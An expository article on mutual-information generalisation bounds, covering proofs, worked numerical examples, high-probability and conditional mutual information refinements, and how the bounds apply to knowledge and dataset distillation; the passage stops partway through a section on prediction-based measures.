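# Mutual-information generalisation bounds and their use in analyses of distillation

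## The generalisation gap, mutual information and distillation

A mutual-information generalisation bound limits how much a trained model's average error on new data can differ from its average error on its training data. The limit depends on how much information the model carries about the particular training examples. If it carries none, it does equally well, on average, on training data and new data. It may have fitted noise if it carries a lot. These bounds grew out of work in statistics, computer science and information theory in the 2010s. They are relevant to distillation, which builds a smaller model or dataset from a larger one, because a student model's training material is usually derived from the original data. Ignoring this connection can make the calculated limit too low.

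### Loss, risk and the gap

A learner takes in training data S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ), n independent draws from an unknown distribution μ, and outputs a model W. In a medical problem, each Zᵢ might be a patient record with a diagnosis, and W the weights of a network that predicts the diagnosis. The learner may use randomness, such as random starting weights, so the same S can lead to different models. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) describe the learner as a communication channel with S as its input and W as its output.

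A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores model w on example z, and lower is better. A common choice for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Two averages of the loss matter:

- the population risk L_μ(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], the expected loss on a new example from μ;
- the empirical risk L_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, Zᵢ), the average loss on the n training examples.

The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk, L_μ(W) − L_S(W). A classifier with 2% error on its training data and 10% on new patients has a gap of 0.08. We can compute the empirical risk from the training data, but not the population risk, because μ is unknown. A bound on the gap lets us use the empirical risk to bound the population risk. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that always predicts "healthy", regardless of the training data, has an expected gap of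 zero however many patients it misclassifies.

Mutual-information bounds are mostly on the expected gap, averaged over draws of S and the learner's randomness. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) separates these from guarantees that hold with high probability for the one dataset a practitioner has. High-probability guarantees are arguably closer to practice, but bounds on the average are easier to work with.

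### Picking the best of many coin flippers

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so every predictor is wrong half the time on new data. Before seeing any data, someone writes down 1,000 predictors, each a list of guesses made by flipping another coin. They then receive 100 labelled examples.

A predictor picked in advance, such as number 17, makes 50 errors on the 100 labels on average, give or take 5. Its training average is a fair estimate, and its expected gap is zero, because the choice did not depend on the labels.

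If we now score all 1,000 predictors and keep the one with the fewest errors, that predictor makes about 34 errors on average, but it is still wrong half the time on new data. The expected gap is about 0.16. Each predictor's score is still unbiased on its own, so the gap comes entirely from selecting a predictor and evaluating it on the same labels.

The list of candidates need not be explicit. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) give an example with n samples of d attributes, all pure standard normal noise. An analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then uses those signs to combine the attributes into one linear score of unit length. Each of the d checks looks harmless, but together they select one of 2ᵈ possible combinations. The score's true mean is zero, but its expected average on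 the sample is √(2d/(πn)), or about 0.80 when d = n.

A fresh test set solves this problem only the first time it is used. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same test set. Final scoring on unused data often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set.

### Measuring information

The bias in these examples grows with how strongly the choice depends on the data, so the theory requires a measure of that dependence. All logarithms below are natural, so information is measured in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

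The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. It is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate it with a fair die P and a loaded die Q that lands only on even numbers. Each even number is twice as likely under Q as under P, so D(Q‖P) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. But D(P‖Q) is infinite, because the fair die can land on odd numbers, which have probability zero under Q.

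Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It also equals how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time, I(X;Y) is about 0.368 nats. A perfect report would give 0.693 nats, and an unrelated one would give 0.

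Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X and Y still share once Z is known. If T is a copy of a fair coin S, and W is a copy of T, then I(S;W) = 0.693 but I(S;W|T) = 0, because T already determines S. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two independent fair coins share no information, but once it is known whether they match, each determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 0.693.

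The chain rule splits information into instalments:

I(S;T,W) = I(S;T) + I(S;W|T).

If S is a pair of fair coin flips, T is the first flip and W is the second, then T and W each contribute 0.693 nats of information about S, for a total of 1.386 nats.

If W is produced from T with no further access to S, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;W) ≤ I(S;T), since processing cannot create information about the data. For example, if the coin report that is wrong 10% of the time passes through a second reporter who is also wrong 10% of the time, its information about the coin falls from 0.368 to about 0.222 nats.

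The bounds also require the loss to be sub-Gaussian. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Formally, E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ. Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = 1/2. For example, if the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and λ = 2, the left side is 1.543 and the right side is 1.649. Averaging n independent losses reduces σ to σ/√n, so the average over 100 examples has σ = 0.05. Some authors use σ for a single loss and others use it for the average. Chen (2022), in *A short note on the information bounds of generalization errors*, uses it for the average, so the sample size seems to disappear from the formula.

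Chen's note also shows why dependence is the right thing to measure. The expected empirical risk is the average loss of the model W on the dataset S it was trained on. The expected population risk is the average loss of W on an independent dataset of the same size. The expected gap is the difference between the two, so it is zero if W and S are independent.

### From adaptive data analysis to general learners

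The modern line of work began with adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst chooses each new question after seeing earlier answers from the same data. Dwork and colleagues (2014, conference version 2015) observed that ordinary sample averages can safely answer only about as many adaptive questions as there are samples, and that adding calibrated noise to the answers greatly raises that number. They used differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output.

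Dwork, Feldman and colleagues followed up with *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which added an argument based on description length. If everything the analyst has learned fits in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible outcomes, and the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2ᵇ. They connected this argument to the privacy argument using a worst-case quantity called max-information.

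Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replaced the worst case with an average. They considered an analyst who reports one of finitely many estimates. For estimates that are averages over n samples, they proved that the expected bias is at most σ√(2I/n), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the full set of estimates. A choice fixed in advance has I = 0 and no bias. Picking the best of N candidates gives I at most log N. Picking at random among the best N₀ lowers this bound to log(N/N₀). For the coin flippers, with 100 examples and σ = 1/2, the figures are as follows.

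| How the predictor is chosen | Information, at most (nats) | Expected training errors out of 100 | Expected gap | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 2.30 | about 42 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| At random from the best 100 of 1,000 | 2.30 | about 41 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Best of 1,000 | 6.91 | about 34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The limits are close to the true gaps here, and Russo and Zou note that the match becomes exact as the number of candidates grows if the estimates are normally distributed. The two middle rows show that an analyst who looks at 1,000 predictors but chooses loosely has about as small a gap as one who looks at 10 and chooses greedily.

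Mutual information also depends on the data distribution, unlike the number of candidates. Suppose one of the 1,000 predictors had a true error of only 10%. It would be selected on almost every dataset, so the identity of the selected predictor would carry almost no information about the sample. The bias would nearly vanish, even though the procedure and the number of candidates are unchanged.

Russo and Zou's result covers only finite sets of models, which excludes most of machine learning, where the candidates are all possible settings of a network's weights. Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite sets, using I(S;W) to measure dependence, and obtained a bound of the same form, √(2σ²I(S;W)/n). Hellström and colleagues trace the core idea to work in the late 1990s on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which compare the learner's distribution over models with a reference distribution. They say that the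 two literatures developed almost in parallel.

### Two kinds of distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which may be labels, probabilities or, for language models, text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used the teacher's class probabilities as "soft targets". A teacher that recognises a handwritten 2 also assigns small probabilities to 3 and 7, and their ratio indicates which of those digits the 2 resembles more. Because these probabilities are tiny, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution with a "temperature" setting before training the student on it. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one trained without distillation or regularisation made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's soft targets reduced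 its errors to 74.

In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After a correction to one bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The experiment shows how much a student can learn from the teacher's outputs about a digit it has never seen. It does not measure I(S;W), because knowing what 3s look like in general is different from retaining information about particular training images.

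Dataset distillation shrinks the training data rather than the model. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, compressed the 60,000 MNIST training images into 10 synthetic ones, one per digit. A network with fixed starting weights reached 94% accuracy after training on those 10, against 99% with the full set. The method starts with random images. It repeatedly takes a training step on them, computes the resulting network's loss on the real training data, and adjusts the pixels to reduce that loss. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, instead adjust the images until training on them leads a network to weights like those of "expert" networks trained on the real data. In both methods, the synthetic images are a function of the training set S.

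A student can depend on labels it was never shown if those labels were used to select its teacher. Suppose the teacher is the best of the 1,000 coin flippers, and a student learns to imitate it perfectly on fresh inputs without seeing the original 100 labels. The student will still make about 34 errors on those 100 examples and be wrong half the time on new ones, so its generalisation gap is the same as the teacher's.

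With fresh inputs, everything the student carries about S has to pass through the teacher, and the data-processing inequality gives I(S;W) ≤ I(S;T). Hinton and colleagues found, however, that reusing the teacher's own training set as the student's inputs works well. S then reaches the student by two routes, and the chain rule gives

I(S;W) ≤ I(S;T) + I(S;W|T).

An analysis that treats the teacher and its labels as fixed parts of the problem includes only the second term. This mistake is clearest in dataset distillation, where k synthetic images take the teacher's place. A student trained only on those images adds no information about S beyond what they contain, so the second term is zero even though the student's gap on S may not be. The dependence correction restores the missing first term. That term is zero when the data used to measure the gap played no part in building the teacher or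 the synthetic set.

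## Deriving the mutual-information bound and reading its rate

The theorem of Xu and Raginsky has two conditions. The n examples in S must be independent draws from μ, and for every fixed model w, the loss ℓ(w, Z) on a random example must be σ-sub-Gaussian. Then

|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n).

For a loss between a and b, σ is (b − a)/2, and the right side becomes (b − a)√(I(S;W)/(2n)). For 0–1 loss it is √(I(S;W)/(2n)). So if a classifier carries 50 nats of information about its 10,000 training examples, its expected error on new data is within 0.05 of its expected training error.

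### The proof

The proof compares the real pair (S, W) with an independent pair. Let W̄ be a model with the same distribution as W but independent of S, and define

g(w, s) = L_s(w) − L_μ(w),

the empirical risk minus the population risk, which is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. The average of g(W̄, S) is zero. The question is how far the average can move from zero when W depends on S.

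**Step 1: the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.** For any distributions P and Q, and any function F for which E_Q[exp(F)] is finite,

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[exp(F)].

To see why, let Q_F be the distribution obtained by multiplying the probabilities under Q by exp(F) and rescaling them to sum to one. The definition of KL divergence gives D(P‖Q_F) = D(P‖Q) − E_P[F] + log E_Q[exp(F)], and a KL divergence is never negative. So the average of F can be much larger under P than under Q only if P is far from Q or F is sometimes very large under Q.

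Now let P be the distribution of (S, W), let Q be the distribution of (S, W̄), and let F = λg for some number λ. The divergence between these two distributions is I(S;W) by definition, so

I(S;W) ≥ λE[g(W, S)] − log E[exp(λg(W̄, S))].

**Step 2: the sub-Gaussian condition.** For a fixed model w, g(w, S) is an average of n independent terms, each σ-sub-Gaussian with mean zero. The average is therefore σ/√n-sub-Gaussian, and E[exp(λg(w, S))] is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). This limit is the same for every w, so it also holds on average over W̄. Substituting it and dividing by a positive λ gives

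E[g(W, S)] ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

**Step 3: the best λ.** As λ grows, the first term on the right falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2nI(S;W))/σ, where it is √(2σ²I(S;W)/n). Negative values of λ give the same bound on −g, which is why the theorem has an absolute value. If I(S;W) = 0, letting λ tend to zero shows that the gap is zero.

For the best of 1,000 coin flippers, the best λ is about 74 and each term is about 0.093, which gives the limit of 0.19 found earlier.

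### Why the proof needs the centred quantity

The 2017 proof by Xu and Raginsky applies Donsker–Varadhan to the empirical risk L_s(w) without subtracting L_μ(w). They reasoned that because L_S(w) is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, L_S(W̄) must be too. An appendix to *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) shows that this does not follow. Its counterexample is f(w, s) = w + s, where s is standard normal and w is drawn independently from a Cauchy distribution. For each fixed w, f is 1-sub-Gaussian, but when w is random, f is not sub-Gaussian because the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails leave it without a mean.

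Bounded losses have the same problem. Suppose n = 10,000 and W̄ is equally likely to be a model with 10% error or one with 50% error. The empirical risk of either fixed model has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. But the empirical risk of W̄ is close to 0.1 half the time and close to 0.5 the other half, so its standard deviation is about 0.2. More data would not reduce this, because it comes from the difference between the models rather than from sampling noise. A bound that used 0.2 in place of 0.005 would therefore not shrink with n.

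Subtracting each model's own population risk removes this variation. The quantity g(w, S) has mean zero for every w, so averaging over models adds nothing to its spread. According to the appendix, the original argument works only when all models have the same population risk, in which case there is no reason to learn from data. The correction does not change the theorem or its constant. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the gap from the start.

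### What to check before using the bound

The examples must be independent, because Step 2 relies on averaging to shrink σ to σ/√n. If a dataset of 10,000 scans comes from 100 patients, with 100 nearly identical scans each, its average loss fluctuates about as much as an average over 100 examples. The n in the bound should then be 100, which makes the bound ten times larger for the same mutual information.

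For each fixed model, the loss on a random example must be σ-sub-Gaussian. Every bounded loss meets this condition, but the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, may not, because a confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. One remedy is to clip the loss at a maximum value. Another is to use a version of the bound for "sub-gamma" losses, which have somewhat heavier tails. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) derives this version. It adds a term cI(S;W)/n to the bound, where c measures how much heavier the tails are. If I(S;W) is 50 nats, n = 10,000 and c = 1, the extra term is 0.005.

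The sample size n and the mutual information must both refer to the dataset on which the gap is measured. Suppose a team trains a network on 10,000 examples, saves 20 versions along the way, and keeps the one with the lowest error on 500 separate validation examples. The choice carries at most log 20, or about 3.0 nats, of information about the validation set. The expected gap between validation error and error on new data is then at most √(3.0/1,000), or about 0.055. Using n = 10,000 would wrongly give 0.012. Likewise, if a student's gap is measured on its teacher's n training examples, the denominator should use n rather than the number m of examples the student saw.

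Information in bits needs converting to nats. Forgetting to do so makes the bound about 20% larger than necessary, but it remains valid.

### Information about the empirical risks alone

Russo and Zou's version of the bound uses I(Λ(S);W) in place of I(S;W), where Λ(S) is the list of empirical risks of all the available models on S. Xu and Raginsky show that this version also holds for infinite sets of models. Because Λ(S) is a function of S, I(Λ(S);W) is never larger than I(S;W). The two are equal if the learner uses S only through the empirical risks.

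Russo and Zou consider an analyst who measures many biological markers on n people, selects the marker with the largest sample variance, and reports its sample mean. For independent normal data, a sample's mean and variance are independent, so the selection carries no information about the sample means and the reported mean is unbiased.

With 1,000 markers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and n = 100, the choice carries 6.91 nats of information about the dataset as a whole. The bound based on all of that information is 0.37, although the true bias is zero. The bias depends on information about the sampling errors in the reported quantities, and a choice can depend heavily on the data without revealing anything about those errors.

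Still, most later work uses I(S;W). Xu and Raginsky argue that it can be much easier to evaluate and gives better guidance for designing algorithms. The chain rule also applies to it directly in the teacher-student setting.

### Finite sets of models

The simplest way to limit I(S;W) is to count the possible outputs. The entropy H(W) is the uncertainty about which model the learner will produce. Learning S cannot remove more uncertainty than there was, so I(S;W) ≤ H(W). With N possible models, H(W) is at most log N, and the bound becomes

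|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2σ² log N/n).

For 0–1 loss and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.019 for 1,000 models and 0.026 for a million. Squaring the number of models multiplies the bound by only √2. Any model stored in a computer belongs to a finite set, but that set can be enormous. A network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the mutual information can be as high as 5,545 nats, which gives a bound of 0.53.

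The entropy is far below log N when one model is much better than the rest. If the learner picks that model on 99% of datasets and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 999, H(W) is about 0.125 nats and the bound falls from 0.019 to 0.0025.

If a learner always picks the model with the lowest training error, a bound on the expected gap between training error and true error also limits the selected model's expected true error. This is because, as Xu and Raginsky note, the lowest training error in the set is, on average, no higher than the true error of the best model. If the best of 1,000 classifiers has a true error of 5% and the expected gap is at most 1.9 percentage points, the selected classifier has an expected true error of at most 6.9%.

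### How fast the bound shrinks

The bound is proportional to the square root of I(S;W)/n, the information per training example. If the information stays below a fixed limit as the dataset grows, the bound falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. But learners often extract more information from larger datasets. The table gives the bound for 0–1 loss under three patterns of growth in I(S;W).

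| Information (nats) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| (d/2)·log n, with d = 100 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 per example | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

For a model with d adjustable parameters, the mutual information typically grows as (d/2)·log n. Sampling noise usually limits the precision of each estimated parameter to around 1/√n, so each has about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes (1/2)·log n nats.

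Xu and Raginsky make this exact by rounding the weights to a grid. If the weights lie within distance B of the origin in d dimensions, a grid of at most (2B√(dn))ᵈ points is enough to put every possible setting within 1/√n of a grid point. The logarithm of that number is (d/2)·log n plus d·log(2B√d), and the second term does not depend on n. For d = 100, B = 1 and n = 10,000, including the second term raises the total from 461 to 760 nats and the bound from 0.15 to 0.19.

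This guarantee applies to the rounded model. Without rounding or added noise, the mutual information can be infinite, as *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) explains for a learner that computes continuous weights deterministically from continuous data.

Logarithmic growth can also follow from a finite VC dimension, even if the class contains infinitely many classifiers. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For fixed inputs with random labels, Russo and Zou show that the predictions of a classifier from a class of VC dimension d carry at most d·log(en/d) nats of information about the labels, provided n is at least d. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 561 nats, which gives a bound of 0.17.

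When the information grows in proportion to n, the bound does not fall as n increases, and sometimes the gap does not either. For example, a learner that memorises fair coin flips as labels for n fixed inputs makes no training errors but is wrong half the time on fresh flips, so its gap is 0.5 for every n. The memorised labels carry 0.693 nats each, so the bound is √(0.693/2), or about 0.59.

The square root can also be pessimistic. Under some conditions the gap falls in proportion to 1/n, and finer bounds can capture this.

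### From the average gap to a single dataset

The theorem limits the average gap, in which positive and negative gaps cancel. A learner whose gap is +0.1 on half of all datasets and −0.1 on the other half has an expected gap of zero, though its training error is always misleading. The expected absolute gap rules out this cancellation. Xu and Raginsky prove that

E|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(2σ²(I(S;W) + log 2)/n).

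The extra log 2 accounts for the sign of the gap. Let R be +1 or −1 so that R·g(W, S) is the absolute gap. Since R has two possible values, the pair (W, R) carries at most log 2 nats more information about S than W does. For each fixed w and r, r·g(w, S) still has mean zero and is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian, so the same proof applies with (W, R) in place of W.

At 50 nats and n = 10,000, the extra term raises the bound only from 0.0500 to 0.0503. Russo and Zou's earlier bound on the absolute gap multiplies the information term by a constant of up to 36, which would give 1.8 here and is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) points out that some extra term is unavoidable. Even a model chosen independently of S has a training error that fluctuates around its true error by an amount of order 1/√n.

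For a high-probability guarantee, Xu and Raginsky prove that the absolute gap exceeds α with probability at most β if

n = (8σ²/α²)(I(S;W)/β + log(2/β)).

Their proof adapts a "monitor" argument from work on differential privacy. In this argument, the learner runs separately on 1/β independent datasets, with 1/β rounded down to a whole number. A monitor who knows every model's population risk picks the run with the largest absolute gap and reports its model, its position in the list and the sign of its gap.

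The runs together carry at most I(S;W)/β nats about their datasets, and the monitor's choice adds at most log(2/β). The same argument as before then bounds the expected size of the largest gap by √((2σ²/n)(I(S;W)/β + log(2/β))). If each run had a gap above α with probability greater than β, then with probability greater than 1/2 at least one run would have such a gap, and the expected largest gap would exceed α/2. This contradicts the bound when n is as large as the formula requires.

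The term I(S;W)/β means that this guarantee requires many examples. The table shows how many are enough to keep the absolute gap within 0.05 with 95% probability, for 0–1 loss and I(S;W) = 50 nats. The alternatives in the lower rows are explained below.

| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Expected absolute gap with Markov's inequality | 4,060,000 |
| Xu and Raginsky's monitor argument | 803,000 |
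| Bassily and colleagues' tail bound | 293,000 |
| Issa and colleagues' tightest form | 201,000 |
| Maximal leakage of 50 nats | 10,700 |
| Model independent of the data | 738 |

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds α with probability at most its average divided by α. Applying this to the absolute gap makes n grow as 1/β². The monitor argument improves this to 1/β.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) obtains a smaller constant by comparing probabilities directly. If model and data were independent, a gap above α would have probability at most 2·exp(−2nα²) for 0–1 loss. The paper limits how much dependence can raise this probability, and shows that it stays below (I(S;W) + 1)/(2nα² − 1), with information in bits. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) finds the smallest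 bound possible for a general pair of distributions using only the KL divergence between them and the event's probability under independence. This bound still grows as 1/β. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves the inequalities for several other divergences but leaves the one for KL divergence unchanged.

Bassily and colleagues also construct a learner that shows why this limitation is real. The inputs come uniformly from a very large set, and every correct label is 1. The learner has a list of roughly 2ⁿ/n subsets, each covering at most half of the inputs, chosen so that all n training inputs fall inside a single subset with probability between 1/n and 4/n. When this happens, the learner outputs a classifier that predicts 1 inside that subset and 0 elsewhere. This classifier makes no training errors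 but is wrong on at least half of new inputs. Otherwise, the learner outputs the correct classifier, which always predicts 1.

Identifying the subset reveals about n bits, but this happens on only about one dataset in n, so the average is only a few bits. A learner can therefore have a small I(S;W) and still fail severely on those rare datasets. In general, a learner with average information I(S;W) can reveal about I(S;W)/β on a fraction β of datasets and almost nothing on the rest.

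*Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) makes the distinction precise with the information density ι(W, S). This is the logarithm of how much more likely a particular model and dataset are to occur together than they would be if independent. Its average is I(S;W). For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, an exponential inequality in that paper implies that, with probability at least 1 − β,

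L_μ(W) − L_S(W) ≤ (ι(W, S) + log(1/β))/λ + λσ²/(2n).

Requiring high confidence adds only a log(1/β) term here, but the bound depends on the density for the particular draw, which can be much larger than its average.

The choice of λ also needs more care in high-probability bounds. In the proof for the expected gap, the best λ depends only on n, σ and I(S;W), which don't vary with the sampled dataset. In many high-probability bounds, the information term depends on the dataset, and so does the best λ. Banerjee and Montúfar identify two published bounds that are incorrect because they optimise λ for the dataset without correcting for that choice. A valid bound has to hold simultaneously for all candidate values of λ, which adds a small term.

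Replacing mutual information, which is an average, with maximal leakage, a worst-case measure, avoids the factor 1/β. For a finite set of models, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the sum, over all models, of the highest probability that any dataset gives to each model. It is never smaller than I(S;W). If the maximal leakage is L, the number of examples needed is (2σ²/α²)(L + log(2/β)), which grows only logarithmically as β shrinks.

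For N possible models, L and I(S;W) are both at most log N. In the example with 1,000 models and n = 10,000, the absolute gap is therefore at most 0.023 with 95% probability, while the expected gap is at most 0.019. The learner that Bassily and colleagues constructed has only a few bits of mutual information, but its maximal leakage is close to n bits, because for each of its roughly 2ⁿ/n bad classifiers there is a dataset on which it outputs that classifier with certainty.

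## Choosing a finer measure when mutual information is infinite or too large

I(S;W) can be infinite when a learner computes a real-valued output without rounding or added noise, and the basic bound is then infinite too. Suppose the output is the average of 100 measured heights. Someone who knows the heights can state the average to any number of decimal places, while someone who doesn't can guess only the first digit or two. Every further digit carries information about the data, and the number of digits is unlimited. Yet the generalisation gap can be tiny, because almost none of this information affects it. Finer measures leave out much of the information that doesn't affect the gap.

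### The mean of a normal sample

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) works through a case where the true generalisation gap is known. Each example Zᵢ is a number drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance v. The learner outputs the sample average W, and the loss is the squared distance (W − Z)².

A new example has variance v around θ, and W has variance v/n around θ, so the expected population risk is v + v/n. W is the mean of the training examples, so they lie closer to it on average than a new example does, and the expected empirical risk is v − v/n. The expected gap is therefore 2v/n. With v = 1 and n = 100, the two risks are 1.01 and 0.99, and the gap is 0.02.

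I(S;W) is infinite here, but W reveals little about any one example, because the other n − 1 obscure it. The squared correlation between W and Zᵢ is 1/n, which for normal variables gives

I(W;Zᵢ) = ½·log(n/(n − 1)).

For n = 100 this is 0.0050 nats, or about 0.50 nats summed over all 100 examples. The rest of the infinite total is information about combinations of examples. For instance, W and 99 of the examples together determine the last one exactly.

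Bu and colleagues prove a bound that uses only the per-example information. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian,

|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²I(W;Zᵢ)).

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan argument with n = 1 to each pair (W, Zᵢ) and averages the results. For independent examples, the terms I(W;Zᵢ) sum to at most I(S;W), so this bound is never worse than the basic one.

The squared loss is not sub-Gaussian, because its upper tail is too heavy. But bounding a positive gap requires only a light lower tail, and a more general version of the theorem covers this case. It gives the bound v·((n + 1)/n)·√(2·log(n/(n − 1))), which is finite but falls only as 1/√n, while the true gap falls as 1/n.

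The per-example bound can be close to the true gap despite its square root. In another example from the same paper, the data are standard normal points in the plane, the learner outputs the direction of their average, and the loss is the negative of a new point's component along that direction. I(S;W) is again infinite, but the true gap is √(π/(2n)), and the per-example bound approaches it as n grows.

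### Recovering the 1/n rate

The normal-mean bound is loose because most of the variation in (W − Z)² comes from the distance between Z and θ, which no choice of model can change. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) cancel this variation in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* by subtracting the loss of the best possible model, w*, which here is θ. The result is the excess loss, ℓ(W, Z) − ℓ(w*, Z). Because w* does not depend on the sample, its expected gap is zero, so the subtraction leaves the learner's expected gap unchanged.

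For large enough n, the excess loss has σ² = 8v²/n, which shrinks as W approaches θ. The per-example information also falls as 1/n, so the square root of its product with σ² does too. The bound is at most 2√2·v/(n − 1). The table compares the results for v = 1.

| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.00020 |
| Basic bound | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Per-example bound, using the loss | 0.143 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
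| Per-example bound, using the excess loss | 0.029 | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |

Wu and colleagues generalise this with their (η, c)-central condition. Roughly, it requires the excess loss to vary little whenever its average is small. For learners that minimise training error, the bound is then proportional to the per-example information rather than its square root. A relaxed condition gives rates between 1/√n and 1/n.

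The coin flippers from earlier fail this condition. All of them have the same true error, so their expected excess loss is zero, yet any two disagree on about half of the examples. The condition can be difficult to check because w* is unknown, so an analyst usually has to argue for it from the structure of the problem.

### Hiding the training set among twice as many examples

Per-example information can also be infinite. If the data are continuous and a learner copies its first training example into its output, then I(W;Z₁) = ∞, although copying one example out of thousands barely affects the generalisation gap.

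Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solve this by asking how well someone could recognise the training data, rather than how much of it they could reconstruct. Imagine 2n examples arranged in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin decides which example goes into the training set, and the learner never sees the other. Let Z̃ be the full set of 2n examples, called the supersample, and let U be the n coin flips. The measure is

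I(W;U|Z̃),

the information the model gives about the coin flips to someone who already has all 2n examples. It can never exceed n·log 2, the total information in n fair flips. Copying one training example into the output reveals one flip, or 0.693 nats. The supersample exists only for the analysis and does not change how the learner works.

For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

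|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2I(W;U|Z̃)/n).

The expected gap equals the average, over pairs, of the loss on the left-out example minus the loss on the training example. If we used new coin flips after training to relabel which example in each pair was left out, this difference would average zero. So any gap must come from dependence between the model and the original flips, and the Donsker–Varadhan argument limits the size of the gap.

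The difference between two losses ranges from −1 to 1, so σ is 1 here rather than 1/2. For the same amount of information, the supersample bound is therefore twice the basic one. I(W;U|Z̃) is never larger than I(S;W), but the supersample bound is better only when I(W;U|Z̃) is less than a quarter of I(S;W). The bound can also be vacuous even though I(W;U|Z̃) is finite. When I(W;U|Z̃) is at its maximum of n·log 2, the bound is 1.18, and it drops below 1 only when I(W;U|Z̃) is less than 0.5 nats per pair.

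Steinke and Zakynthinou show that this information is at most k·log(2n) if k of the training examples are enough to determine the model. They also show that, for any class of VC dimension d, some learner that minimises training error has at most d·log n + 2. Threshold classifiers, which label every number above a cut-off as positive, have d = 1. With n = 10,000, the limit on the information is 11.2 nats and the generalisation bound is 0.047, although I(S;W) can be infinite for these classifiers.

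The rate improves when the empirical risk is zero. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the expected population risk is at most twice the expected empirical risk plus 3I(W;U|Z̃)/n. For a threshold classifier with no training errors, this bound is 0.0034. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) sharpens the constant for zero empirical risk, and its result implies a bound of I(W;U|Z̃)/(n·log 2), or 0.0016 for the same classifier.

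The log 2 is the information in one fair coin flip, about 0.693 nats. If a classifier makes no training errors, any mistake within a pair must be on the left-out example, which reveals the coin flip. An error rate of 1% on new data therefore reveals at least 0.01 × 0.693 nats per pair. The bound has no square root because the information grows in proportion to the error rate rather than its square. The bound falls as 1/n if the total information stays fixed, and as (log n)/n if the information grows logarithmically with n.

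### Measuring predictions and losses

The supersample measure still fails for many neural networks. If training is deterministic, each sequence of coin flips usually produces slightly different weights. Someone with all 2n examples could in principle retrain the network on every possible selection and find the one that gives the same weights. The weights then determine all n flips, and the bound is vacuous.

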